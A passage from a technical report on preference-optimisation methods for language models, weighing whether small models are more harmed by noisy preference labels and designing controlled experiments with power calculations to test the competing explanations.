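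The evidence is stronger for giving uncertain comparisons less weight than for using a global ordering, but it does not show that small models need this reweighting most. On Anthropic-HH, rDPO improved the starting model's win rate by 24.3% for GPT-2-large, compared with 22.2% for DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the improvements were 51.2% and 45.8%, a larger difference. Dr. DPO led DPO by 2.3 points on Pythia-2.8B without added flips, and by 4.6 points on Llama 2 13B. In the rDPO experiments, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used different judges for the two models. None of these comparisons varied both model size and the share of flipped labels.

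## Other reasons why one objective may beat another on a small model

One objective can beat another on a small model for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. A small model can also lose more performance than a large one when labels are flipped, even if it is no more sensitive to noise. Each cause in the table can produce at least one of these results.

| Cause | How it can look like sensitivity to noise |
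|---|---|
| Untuned learning rate and β | Flips change the best settings, so the old ones may suit one model and not another |
| Chance between runs | One unlucky run of the small model looks like a larger loss |
| Answer format | A right answer in the wrong format counts as an error |
| LoRA for large models only | LoRA limits how far the large model can change |
| Few distinct prompts | Repetition leads to overfitting even when every label is right |
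| Weak reference model | Training stalls on good answers that the model finds very improbable |
| Pairs written by other models | The model learns to tell the writers apart, and its own answers do not improve |
| Answer length | Flips reduce the lengthening that training causes, and some judges mark shorter answers down |
| Errors by the judge | Random errors shrink measured differences, more for some models than for others |

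### Twenty objectives on one small model

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest comparison of objectives on small models in this report. Li wrote a program called OXRL that trains every method with the same code, so that only the loss changes. The study covers about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the main test was GSM8K's test set.

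Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems. No variant did significantly better after Li corrected for the 19 comparisons, which lowered the significance threshold from p = 0.05 to 0.0026. ORPO, which combines preference training with imitation of the chosen answer, came closest, solving 53.9% (p = 0.013). The only significant difference was that SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model, did worse than DPO, solving 38.2%.

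This result does not show that the objectives are equally good. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect differences of one percentage point, but ORPO's lead of 4.1 points failed the test. With standard deviations of about two points, a variant would need a lead of seven or eight points to pass reliably.

Li's comparison also doesn't test how well the objectives handle noise. Li describes no flipped labels or other added noise, and wrong labels are probably rare in pairs about problems whose answers a program can check. Two of the variants, CDPO (conservative DPO) and RobustDPO, scored 50.7% and 50.9%, about a point above DPO, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. Li also describes RobustDPO as "distributionally robust", so it may not be the loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed for randomly flipped labels. AOT was not among the 20 objectives.

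The runs were also short. The listed settings imply about 150 updates per run, with eight pairs per update. Many of these objectives give every pair nearly the same weight at the start of training, so a short run leaves them little time to diverge from one another.

### Chance between runs

After the main experiments, Li found that the program had never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data. Runs with different seeds had therefore processed the same pairs in the same order and produced identical models. Li fixed the error and repeated five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO scored 51.2% before the fix and 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2% after it. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. At three billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

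The error also casts doubt on the comparison of 20 objectives. For 12 of them, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, yet Li reports a standard deviation in accuracy of at least 0.6 points for every objective. Li used deterministic decoding, under which identical models should give identical answers, so it is unclear where this variation came from.

If DPO's 2.3-point spread is typical, single runs can easily mislead. A researcher who tested 19 equally good variants once each and reported the best would probably find an "improvement" of about four points over their average through luck alone.

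### SimPO's rise from worst to best

Li found that SimPO was the worst of five methods on the smaller models and the best at seven billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. An answer counted only if it was in the required format, except in the last column, which uses a looser rule that extracts a number from the response.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser rule |
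|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At seven billion parameters, SimPO drops from first under the strict rule to fourth under the looser one. The looser rule can pick the wrong number when more text follows the answer, so neither score is clearly right. SimPO's lead over DPO under the strict rule is only about 1.4 standard errors, based on the number of test problems.

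Format matters even more at three billion parameters. The untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one. Training with DPO raised the strict score but lowered the looser one to 42.9%, so whether it appeared to help depended on the rule. If flipped labels made a model's formatting less consistent, its strict score would fall, and this could be mistaken for a loss of mathematical skill.

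The gap between methods also depends on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a reinforcement-learning method differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder problems.

### Learning rate and β

SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may also come from its settings. Li used a β of 0.1, which is below the search range of 2 to 8 that *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists for SimPO. Li's target margin γ of 0.5 is within the listed range of 0.3 to 1.6. SimPO gives each pair the weight σ(γ − βΔ), where Δ is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's.

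| Δ | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Weight with β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

With Li's settings, training pushes almost as hard on pairs that the model already orders correctly, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the model moves. But another experiment suggests that SimPO can work well on small models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SimPO on chat data beat the same model trained with DPO on 63% of 224 prompts, with answers that were 7% shorter. The experiment used a single seed, but the win rate is almost four standard errors above an even split.

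Tuning can remove differences between objectives. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, on models with three billion parameters or more. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Methods that compare the two answers in a pair tended to do better than those that treat each answer separately, such as APO. Yao and colleagues, who mostly used default settings, got their best result with a version of APO.

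Settings that suit one model may not suit another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that the right β for SimPO depends on how large the reward gaps between answers are. At a gap of 0.5, for example, the gradient almost vanishes with a β of 10 but not with a β of 5. A small and a large model will usually have different gaps on the same pairs. The reference model also matters. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which replaces DPO's usual reference model with a better-trained one, generally needed a larger β than DPO. Viano and colleagues had to retune rival methods for the SmolLM2 models.

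Flipping labels also changes the best settings, because it lowers the best margin much as a larger β would. A β chosen on clean data may therefore be too high for noisy data. If it was already too high for the small model, that model's performance could drop more when labels are flipped, even though a lower β would have prevented much of the drop.

### Few distinct prompts

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. In every preference pair, the chosen answer was Shakespeare's text and the rejected one was the model's own attempt, so wrong labels cannot explain the results. They scored the model's continuations of 12 other sonnets with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with those in the original.

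| Pairs | Distinct prompts | Best gain over supervised fine-tuning | Epoch of best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97, also used in supervised fine-tuning | +0.19 | 2 |
| 65 | 65, not used before | +0.28 | 4 |
| 325 | The same 65 | 0 | 0 |

The 325 pairs combined each of the 65 prompts with five rejected answers. Feng and Yang report that training on them collapsed, which they attribute to repetition of a narrow set of prompts. Someone who knew only that a tiny model failed on a larger preference dataset might have blamed noisy labels.

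Another possible explanation is the number of updates. With eight pairs per batch, one pass takes 41 updates for the set of 325 pairs and nine for the set of 65. A single pass through the larger set therefore took about as many updates as the smaller set needed to reach its best result. Feng and Yang could have separated the two explanations by comparing the runs after equal numbers of updates.

The gains from the smaller sets are also uncertain. Scores from the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.28 when only the sampling seed changed. If each score came from one seed, choosing the best of eight equally good checkpoints would produce an apparent gain of about 0.4. Averaging over the 20 seeds used in the stability check would reduce this to about 0.09.

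Their loss also differs from standard DPO because the printed formula leaves out the reference model. The margin therefore starts at β times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities instead of zero. If the model's own text has a log-probability 20 higher than Shakespeare's, a β of 0.2 gives a starting margin of −4 and a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.5. This could have made training less stable.

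Repeated prompts also matter when labels are actually wrong. If the same bad answer is marked as chosen in five pairs for one prompt, all five push the model in a similar direction. Random errors in a dataset of 325 pairs then have far fewer chances to cancel out than the number of pairs suggests.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Researchers often train every parameter of a small model but use LoRA for a large one to save memory, so any effect of LoRA looks like an effect of model size. Feng and Yang found an effect of LoRA when they trained GPT-2 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with LoRA (from 87.7% to 88.5%), but by only 0.2 points with full fine-tuning (from 89.9% to 90.1%), although each result came from one run.

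In the main comparison, Li used LoRA on the seven-billion-parameter model and full fine-tuning on the smaller ones. To check whether this explained SimPO's rise, Li also tried LoRA on the three-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO scored almost the same with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and DPO's difference of 1.6 points was small enough to be due to chance. But nobody ran full fine-tuning on the seven-billion-parameter model, and severe format problems at three billion parameters could have hidden an effect of LoRA.

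### Weak reference models and pairs written by others

At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, however improbable the answers are. The initial loss therefore does not show whether the model is learning from text it would almost never write. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) studied this problem in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, using five models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. Teacher models with 4 or 8 billion parameters wrote right and wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a program checked them.

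DPO alone matched or beat supervised fine-tuning for most of the models. But Gemma-2-2B scored only 4.3% on MATH-500, close to its score before training. When Tiwari and colleagues first fine-tuned it on correct answers to easy problems, it scored 17.1%. The models that did worse with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning were those that had given the chosen answers the lowest probabilities. Model size predicted the outcome poorly, since the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did well without the initial fine-tuning. Each result comes from one training seed, but Gemma's low score cannot be due to flipped human preferences.

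Pairs written by other models can cause trouble even when the chosen answers are better. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which a large model always writes the chosen answer and a smaller one always writes the rejected answer. Any habit that differs between the two writers then helps to predict the label. If they write independently and use some feature at rates p₁ and p₂, a rule based on that feature alone picks the chosen answer with probability

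½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

For example, if the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers this to 65%. Flips can therefore weaken a misleading cue as well as the true preference, and a model that had relied on the cue might improve.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a language model, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When the answers came from only two models, the average change over several such pairs of models was −0.1 points. Across the models they trained, accuracy on the training pairs was about 27% higher when the answers came from two models, even though benchmark results were worse. In one dataset, a simple classifier perfectly separated chosen from rejected mathematics answers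 using formatting alone.

Models with seven and eight billion parameters also did worse with a single pair of writers, so the problem is not limited to small models. Using nine writers without a judge raised the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma2-2B, but did not help Mistral-7B. Smaller models may rely more on the writers' habits, though these models also come from different families.

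Other experiments on larger models suggest the effect depends on the task. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a nine-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by a three-billion-parameter model, much less than it gained from its own pairs. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did better with its own answers by 5.7 points of length-controlled win rate in mathematics and 7.0 points in coding. It did about three points better with answers from other models in creative writing and personal recommendations.

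### Answer length and errors by the judge

DPO lengthened a small model's answers more than a large one's in *BA-DPO* by Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026). They trained both models on preferences from 227 human annotators, who tended to favour longer answers. Over three seeds, DPO added an average of 96 tokens to the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B (from 289 to 385) and 68 to those of Llama-3.1-8B (from 310 to 378). The smaller model also moved almost twice as far from its reference model, measured by KL divergence per token. However, they used full fine-tuning for the smaller model and LoRA for the larger one, so size, model family and training method could each explain the difference in length.

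It would be easy to mistake a difference like this for sensitivity to noise. Suppose that flipping 20% of the preference labels reduces the lengthening by 40%, as it does the size of the first training step. The small model's answers would then be 38 tokens shorter than after clean training, and the large model's 27 tokens shorter. A judge that favors longer answers would lower the small model's score more, even if the quality of both models' answers had stayed the same. Ferrara and colleagues saw this tendency in a judge's scores for seven eight-billion-parameter models, which rose almost in step with average answer length.

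They also planted a bias unrelated to length. Each answer ended with a signature, and simulated annotators tended to favour women's names. DPO raised the probability of these names from 0.50 to 0.96 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.97 in the large one. Both models learned this systematic error almost completely, so the experiment gives no sign that the small one was more vulnerable. However, with both figures so close to 1, it could not have revealed a modest difference.

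The choice of labeller can also affect answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels that always favoured the larger model's answer. Training on GPT-4o's labels made answers about 200 characters longer, which probably lowered the model's length-controlled win rate. Someone who didn't check length could mistake this effect for a difference in label accuracy.

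Random errors by the judge shrink measured differences, as wrong test labels do. Suppose flipped preference labels lower the true win rate of each of two models from 70% to 60%. A judge that errs 10% of the time would measure a drop of eight points, while one that errs 30% of the time would measure a drop of four. If a small model's answers are harder to judge because both answers being compared are poor, the small model will look less sensitive to noise than it is.

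## Experiments that would separate the causes

Existing studies confound model size with starting skill, tuning, answer format and chance. A factorial experiment could separate their effects by training models on every combination of model size, kind of noise, amount of noise and training objective. This could show whether the same noise does more damage at one size than at another.

### Sizes, noise and objectives

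| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Size (Pythia) | 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters |
| Kind of noise | Flipped pairs or ambiguous pairs |
| Noise rate | 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% |
| Objective | DPO, unpaired AOT, IPO and rDPO |

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* recommends testing at least five sizes from one model family, with the same data and recipe at each size. Pythia qualifies because its 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order. Qwen2.5 would suit a replication of Yao and colleagues' work because it includes the half-billion-parameter model they used, but its models differ in architecture and pre-training settings as well as size.

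Four sizes are the least that could show a trend, and a fifth is worth its cost. For a straight line fitted to m sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* gives the 95% margin of error of the slope as

t · s / √S, where S = (R · ln 10)² · m(m + 1) / [ 12(m − 1) ]

Here s is the scatter of the harm from noise around the line, R is the number of factors of ten that the model sizes span, and t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. If s is one percentage point, the change in harm per doubling of size has a margin of about 1.4 points with the four largest models in the table. Adding the 160-million-parameter model halves that to 0.7. However, the smallest model should be excluded if it can't beat guessing after training on clean pairs, because there is then no improvement for noise to reduce.

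All the models would first get the same supervised fine-tuning. A gold reward model would then label the pairs and later judge the results, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Models of every size should train on the same pairs, with answers drawn equally from all the starting models. Both answers in a pair should come from the same starting model, so that the label can't be inferred from differences in style between models.

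With the gold rewards, researchers can add the two kinds of noise separately. The base dataset would contain only pairs with a clear gap between the gold rewards. To create flipped pairs, they would reverse a random share of the labels. To create ambiguous pairs, they would replace some of the clear pairs with near-ties and label those by coin toss. Half of the coin-toss labels will differ from the gold model's, so a noise rate of 20% requires ambiguous pairs to make up 40% of the data. The near-ties should differ in wording as much as the clear pairs, so that their labels have a comparable effect.

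Many researchers filter out close pairs as noise, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this practice. There is also a mathematical reason to separate flipped labels from ambiguous pairs. At the start of training, 20% flipped labels and 40% ambiguous pairs weaken the average gradient equally. Their effects then diverge, provided that the random labels on the ambiguous pairs cancel out.

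| Margin on clear pairs | Average push, 20% flipped | Average push, 40% ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| 2 | −0.08 | +0.07 |

Flipped pairs stop the margin from growing past 1.39, whereas ambiguous pairs only slow its growth. Their effects might therefore look the same in a short run but differ greatly in a long one.

Another dataset, used as a control, would contain 60% of the clear pairs, all labelled correctly. It would provide about as much net signal as the full set with 20% of its labels flipped, but without contradictory labels. If models trained on the two sets perform equally well, the flips only reduced the signal.

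### Tuning every cell and comparing at equal distance

Using the same training recipe for every model size can favour one size, and so can letting the recipe vary with size in an uncontrolled way. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* encountered the second problem when it reanalysed public data on adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks. The smallest models had trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of resistance appeared to grow as model size to the power 0.60. Among the four smallest models, which had all trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

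Each combination of model size, noise level and objective should be tuned over the same grid, for instance four values of β and three learning rates, rather than trained with the same settings. The best of the 12 settings for each combination should then be run again with new seeds, so that a lucky first run doesn't inflate its result.

Choosing the right β is especially important when comparing objectives. When Melnyk and colleagues varied β, performance generally fell as β rose. Models trained with different objectives but the same β may also end up at different distances from the reference model.

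Researchers should save several checkpoints from each run, measure each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model, and compare win rates at divergences chosen beforehand. Suppose a small model trained on clean pairs reaches a win rate of 36% at a divergence of 10, while the same number of updates on noisy pairs takes it to 30% at a divergence of 6. If the clean run had a win rate of 31% at a divergence of 6, then five of the six percentage points lost came from moving away from the reference model more slowly, and one came from moving in a worse direction.

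The six-point loss matters to someone with a fixed training budget, and the one-point loss is better evidence about sensitivity to noise. Each noisy run should be compared with clean runs on a model of the same size, because a given divergence may mean something different in a small model than in a large one.

### The quantity to estimate

The claim about small models concerns an interaction, the difference between two losses:

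I = (small model's clean score − its noisy score) − (large model's clean score − its noisy score)

A positive value means that noise costs the small model more.

The value of I depends on whether it is calculated from win rates or from their log-odds. The log-odds of a win rate w are ln[w / (1 − w)].

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 36% | 30% | 6 | 0.27 |
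| Large | 60% | 54% | 6 | 0.25 |
| Large, against a weaker opponent | 90% | 84% | 6 | 0.54 |

In points, the interaction is zero because the small model loses as much as the large model in either the second or third row. In log-odds, the small model loses slightly more than the large model in the second row, but half as much as the large model in the third. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could report greater harm to small models, greater harm to large models or no difference.

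Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the gap between their rewards, so equal losses in log-odds are equal losses of reward. This holds exactly only for a single prompt, because win rates average over prompts of varying difficulty. Percentage points are easier to interpret. Either measure would work if the researchers committed to it in advance, along with the noise rate and the two model sizes for the main comparison.

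Experimenters should also decide beforehand what would count as no difference. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* sets a margin around the neutral value and calls a result undetermined if its interval fits none of the registered verdicts. A similar rule here could use a margin of 1.5 points. If the whole 95% interval for I lies above zero, noise harms the small model more. If it lies between −1.5 and +1.5, any difference is too small to matter much. An interval that meets both conditions would indicate a real but minor effect, and one that meets neither would leave the question open.

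### Measuring memorisation, gradient noise and missing capacity

Each of the three hypotheses about capacity needs its own measurement during training, because an interaction alone would not show whether small models memorise more wrong labels, get noisier updates or fall back on easy cues.

**Memorisation.** The test compares flipped training pairs with clean pairs held out from the same source. Suppose a model orders a fraction a of the held-out pairs correctly and has memorised a fraction M of its training pairs, whatever their labels. It then agrees with this share of the flipped labels:

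M + (1 − M)(1 − a) = (1 − a) + M · a

If a model has accuracy a and has memorised a fraction M of its pairs, the excess over its ordinary error rate, 1 − a, is M · a. A model with 60% accuracy that has memorised a tenth of its pairs shows an excess of six points, and one with 80% accuracy that has memorised the same fraction shows eight. The raw excess would make the more accurate model look more prone to memorising, so it has to be divided by a.

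This measurement is precise. A dataset of 60,000 pairs with 20% of labels flipped contains 12,000 flipped pairs. With an equal number of held-out pairs and an error rate near 30%, the excess has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points in a single run. Measuring the excess after each pass through the data would also show when the model starts memorising.

To measure gradient noise, the researchers freeze the model at a checkpoint and compute the gradients of many random batches of B pairs each. The average dot product of the gradients of two different batches estimates |G|², the squared length of the full-data gradient. The average squared length of a single batch gradient estimates |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Subtracting the first average from the second gives an estimate of the noise, tr(Σ)/B.

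They would then compute the gradient of the entire dataset with correct labels and take the cosine between it and each batch gradient. A cosine of 1 means that the batch points exactly the right way, and 0 means that it points nowhere useful. If the flips are random, the expected cosine is roughly

1 / √(1 + noise scale / B)

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which the small model's pairs agree half as well as the large model's. The batch size is 64.

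| Model | Noise scale, clean | Cosine, clean | Noise scale, 20% flips | Cosine, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 99 | 0.63 | 277 | 0.43 |
| Small | 199 | 0.49 | 555 | 0.32 |

Flips reduce the cosine by about a third in each model, so a lower cosine in small models would not show that they are more sensitive to flips. Researchers would also have to intervene, for instance by doubling the small model's batch to 128, which raises its cosine with flips to 0.43, the same as the large model's. If the small model's extra loss from noise then disappears, noisy updates were the cause.

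Models of different sizes have to be compared at equal margins. This is simplest at the first step, when every margin is zero, and later checkpoints can be matched by average margin. It also helps to compute the gradient over the whole noisy dataset. If the labels were flipped at random, this gradient should point in almost the same direction as the gradient over the clean dataset. If it doesn't, the labels contain a systematic error.

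**Missing capacity.** This test would use difficult pairs whose labels are known to be correct. Arithmetic is convenient because the researchers can make the sums longer and still know which answer is correct. They would train each model until its accuracy on these training pairs stopped rising.

If the small model never learns to order correctly labelled training pairs, it lacks something that the large model has, and wrong labels are not the cause. If it orders the training pairs correctly but fails on new sums of the same length, it has memorised answers without learning to add. If it learns to add but needs more passes over the data than the large model, the difference is in learning speed. Yao and colleagues' explanation, "limited representational capacity", does not distinguish between these three outcomes.

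### Controls for AOT

AOT differs from DPO in several ways, and four controls would show which differences matter. All four would use unpaired AOT with 64 pairs per update.

The first control varies how many pairs each sort covers while the update stays the same size. By the earlier calculation, sorting within micro-batches of 1, 8 and 64 pairs would leave about 100%, 50% and 20% of the spread in DPO's margins. With one pair per sort, AOT should reproduce the DPO run apart from rounding error, so this setting also checks the code. Sorting all 64 pairs doesn't require holding them in memory together. The program can compute and sort the rewards, work out each answer's weight, and then go through the micro-batches again to accumulate the weighted gradients. This requires one extra forward pass.

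The second control, random re-matching, pairs each chosen answer with a random rejected answer from the same 64 pairs. This keeps AOT's comparisons between prompts but removes the sorting. It will probably do worse than DPO because it widens the spread of the gaps, by about 41% if the rewards of two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. If it does as well as AOT, sorting is not the source of AOT's advantage. This control doesn't suit paired AOT, because the reference model's log ratios vary so much between pairs that random matching would produce very large gaps.

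The third control is DPO with weights as even as AOT's. After computing DPO's weights for a batch, the program moves each one toward the batch average until they have the same spread as AOT's. In the earlier batch of four, this means keeping 28% of each weight's distance from the average, so the weights of 0.57, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55 become 0.46, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.46. Each answer is still compared with the other answer in its original pair, so if this version matches AOT, the even weights explain AOT's result and comparing distributions was unnecessary.

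The last experiment is ordinary DPO with a larger batch. In the batch of four, even weights smoothed the updates about as much as 12% more pairs would, so DPO with 72 pairs per update should be about as smooth as AOT with 64. A run with 256 pairs would be far smoother than either. If it doesn't beat DPO with 64 pairs, smoother updates can't explain AOT's success. The larger batch makes fewer updates per pass, so the comparison needs checkpoints both at equal numbers of updates and at equal numbers of pairs.

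Melnyk and colleagues tested a variant of AOT that would be easy to add. It replaces the hard sort with a "soft" one, so that the gradient also reflects how a small change in a reward would alter the matching. They report that AOT was robust to the choice of sort, so this experiment should come last.

### Controls for capacity

Even within Pythia, a larger model starts with more skill. It orders more pairs correctly before training, and its margins grow sooner. To separate skill from the number of parameters, the researchers could take a large model's early checkpoint that orders held-out pairs only as well as the finished small model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* mentions that OLMo, a fully open family with 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, comes with intermediate checkpoints.

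If the unfinished large model loses as much from noise as the small model does, starting skill explains the difference. If it loses as little as the finished large model, the number of parameters is the better explanation. The match between the small model and the unfinished large one will be imperfect, since two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Checking that both depend equally on answer length would rule out one obvious difference.

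Another approach varies capacity within a single model, so the knowledge from pre-training stays the same. LoRA adds two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets the number of trainable parameters. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, rank 1 gives 4,096 trainable parameters, rank 16 gives 65,536 and rank 256 gives about a million, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix. If a shortage of trainable parameters makes wrong labels more harmful, noise should do the most harm at rank 1.

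Varying the adapter's rank tests capacity in only one sense. A model adapted at rank 1 still has all its layers and attention heads, so the result would be weak evidence about what a small network can represent. The learning rate also needs tuning at each rank, because the usual implementation scales the adapter's output by a constant divided by the rank.

The experiments also have to include full fine-tuning of both the smallest and largest models. Li's comparison lacked it for the largest.

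### How many prompts and runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two win rates near w, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · w(1 − w) / d²

prompts. Detecting AOT's 1.5-point lead over DPO in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, with win rates near 35%, would take about 16,000 prompts per model, compared with the 805 they used. With 805 independent prompts per model, the chance of detecting it was about 10%, and only a gap of 6.7 points would have given them an 80% chance.

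Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are easy or hard for both. If the two models' results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, about 8,000 shared prompts are enough. The TL;DR test set used by Gao and colleagues has 33,000 entries, so the supply of prompts need not limit an experiment judged by a reward model.

More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, close to what Li found for DPO. A comparison of one run with another then has a standard error of 2.8 points, however many prompts it uses. The number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference d is

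n = 2 · (2.8 · 2 / d)²

which comes to 28 for a gap of 1.5 points.

An interaction combines four averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large and each cell needs twice as many runs. Testing whether AOT reduces the harm from noise more in small models than in large ones means estimating an interaction of three factors. That involves eight cells, and the number of runs per cell doubles again.

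| Size of effect | Runs per arm, simple difference | Runs per cell, size × noise | Runs per cell, size × noise × objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| 3 points | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 6 points | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, since a handful of runs can't give a reliable standard deviation. Showing that an effect is absent also takes more runs than detecting one. If the true interaction were zero, an experiment with 56 runs per cell would have only a 60% chance of producing a 95% interval that fits between −1.5 and +1.5. Raising that chance to 80% would take 75 runs per cell.

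Published experiments fall well short of these numbers. Li claims that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference, which Li equates with 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would take about 25 seeds. But DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 81 seeds per method.

Using the same seeds for both conditions can reduce the noise in the measured gap between them. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) compares a reinforcement-learning method with Bayesian optimisation on Qwen2.5-1.5B and other models, using three or eight seeds per cell, and calculates the gap between the methods separately for each seed. In one setting with eight matched seeds, the average gap had a standard error of 0.1 to 0.5 points on six benchmarks. Those runs changed the model's scores by at most 1.5 points, so results from longer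 preference training would probably vary more.

In the noise experiment, runs with the same seed could use the same prompt order at every noise rate, and the pairs flipped at 10% could stay flipped at 20%. If this gave clean and noisy runs a correlation of 0.5, 28 runs per cell would compare them as precisely as 56 unmatched runs. Each seed should flip a different set of pairs so that the results don't depend on a single draw. The researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the data order, because in Li's program it at first did not.

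The full design has 180 cells, which combine five sizes, four objectives and nine datasets (one clean, four with flips and four with ambiguous pairs). At 56 runs per cell, it needs 10,080 runs, before any tuning. It would be wiser to start with only DPO, two sizes, and clean labels against 40% flips, which takes 224 runs. Li's study was about as large, with about 240 runs that took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. Longer training would cost more. Each seven-billion-parameter run by Melnyk and colleagues used eight GPUs for about an hour, so 112 such runs, half of the 224, would take about 900 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at Li's price, not including evaluation.

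If the first stage found no interaction, the search for its mechanism could stop, though the AOT controls would still be worth running. Measuring memorisation and gradients takes far fewer runs than measuring win rates, because each run supplies thousands of pairs or many batches to measure.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
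|---|---|---|
| Small models memorise more wrong labels | M is higher in the small model, and its extra loss grows with each pass | M is equal or lower, or the full extra loss appears before M rises |
| Small models get noisier updates | Lower cosine at equal margins, and a larger batch removes the extra loss | Equal cosines, or a larger batch leaves the extra loss unchanged |
| Small models fall back on easy cues | The small model fails difficult pairs even with clean labels, and I is zero or negative | It learns those pairs with clean labels and loses them when flips are added |
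| Noise slows learning | The loss shrinks at equal KL divergence and with longer training | The loss is as large at equal KL divergence |
| Starting skill matters, not size | An early checkpoint of a large model loses as much as the small model | The early checkpoint loses as little as the finished large model |
| Too few trainable parameters | Within one model, noise costs more at lower adapter ranks | Noise costs the same at every rank |
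| AOT helps by evening out the weights | DPO with equally even weights matches AOT | It stays behind AOT |
| AOT helps by smoothing updates | DPO with a larger batch matches AOT | A much larger batch does not help DPO |
| AOT helps by comparing answers across prompts | Random re-matching keeps AOT's advantage | Random re-matching does no better than DPO |
| AOT helps by ordering whole distributions | Its advantage grows with the number of pairs sorted, and none of the other controls matches it | Sorting 1 pair and sorting 64 give the same result |
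| AOT protects small models in particular | AOT reduces the harm from noise more in small models than in large ones | The reduction is the same at every size, or greater in large models |
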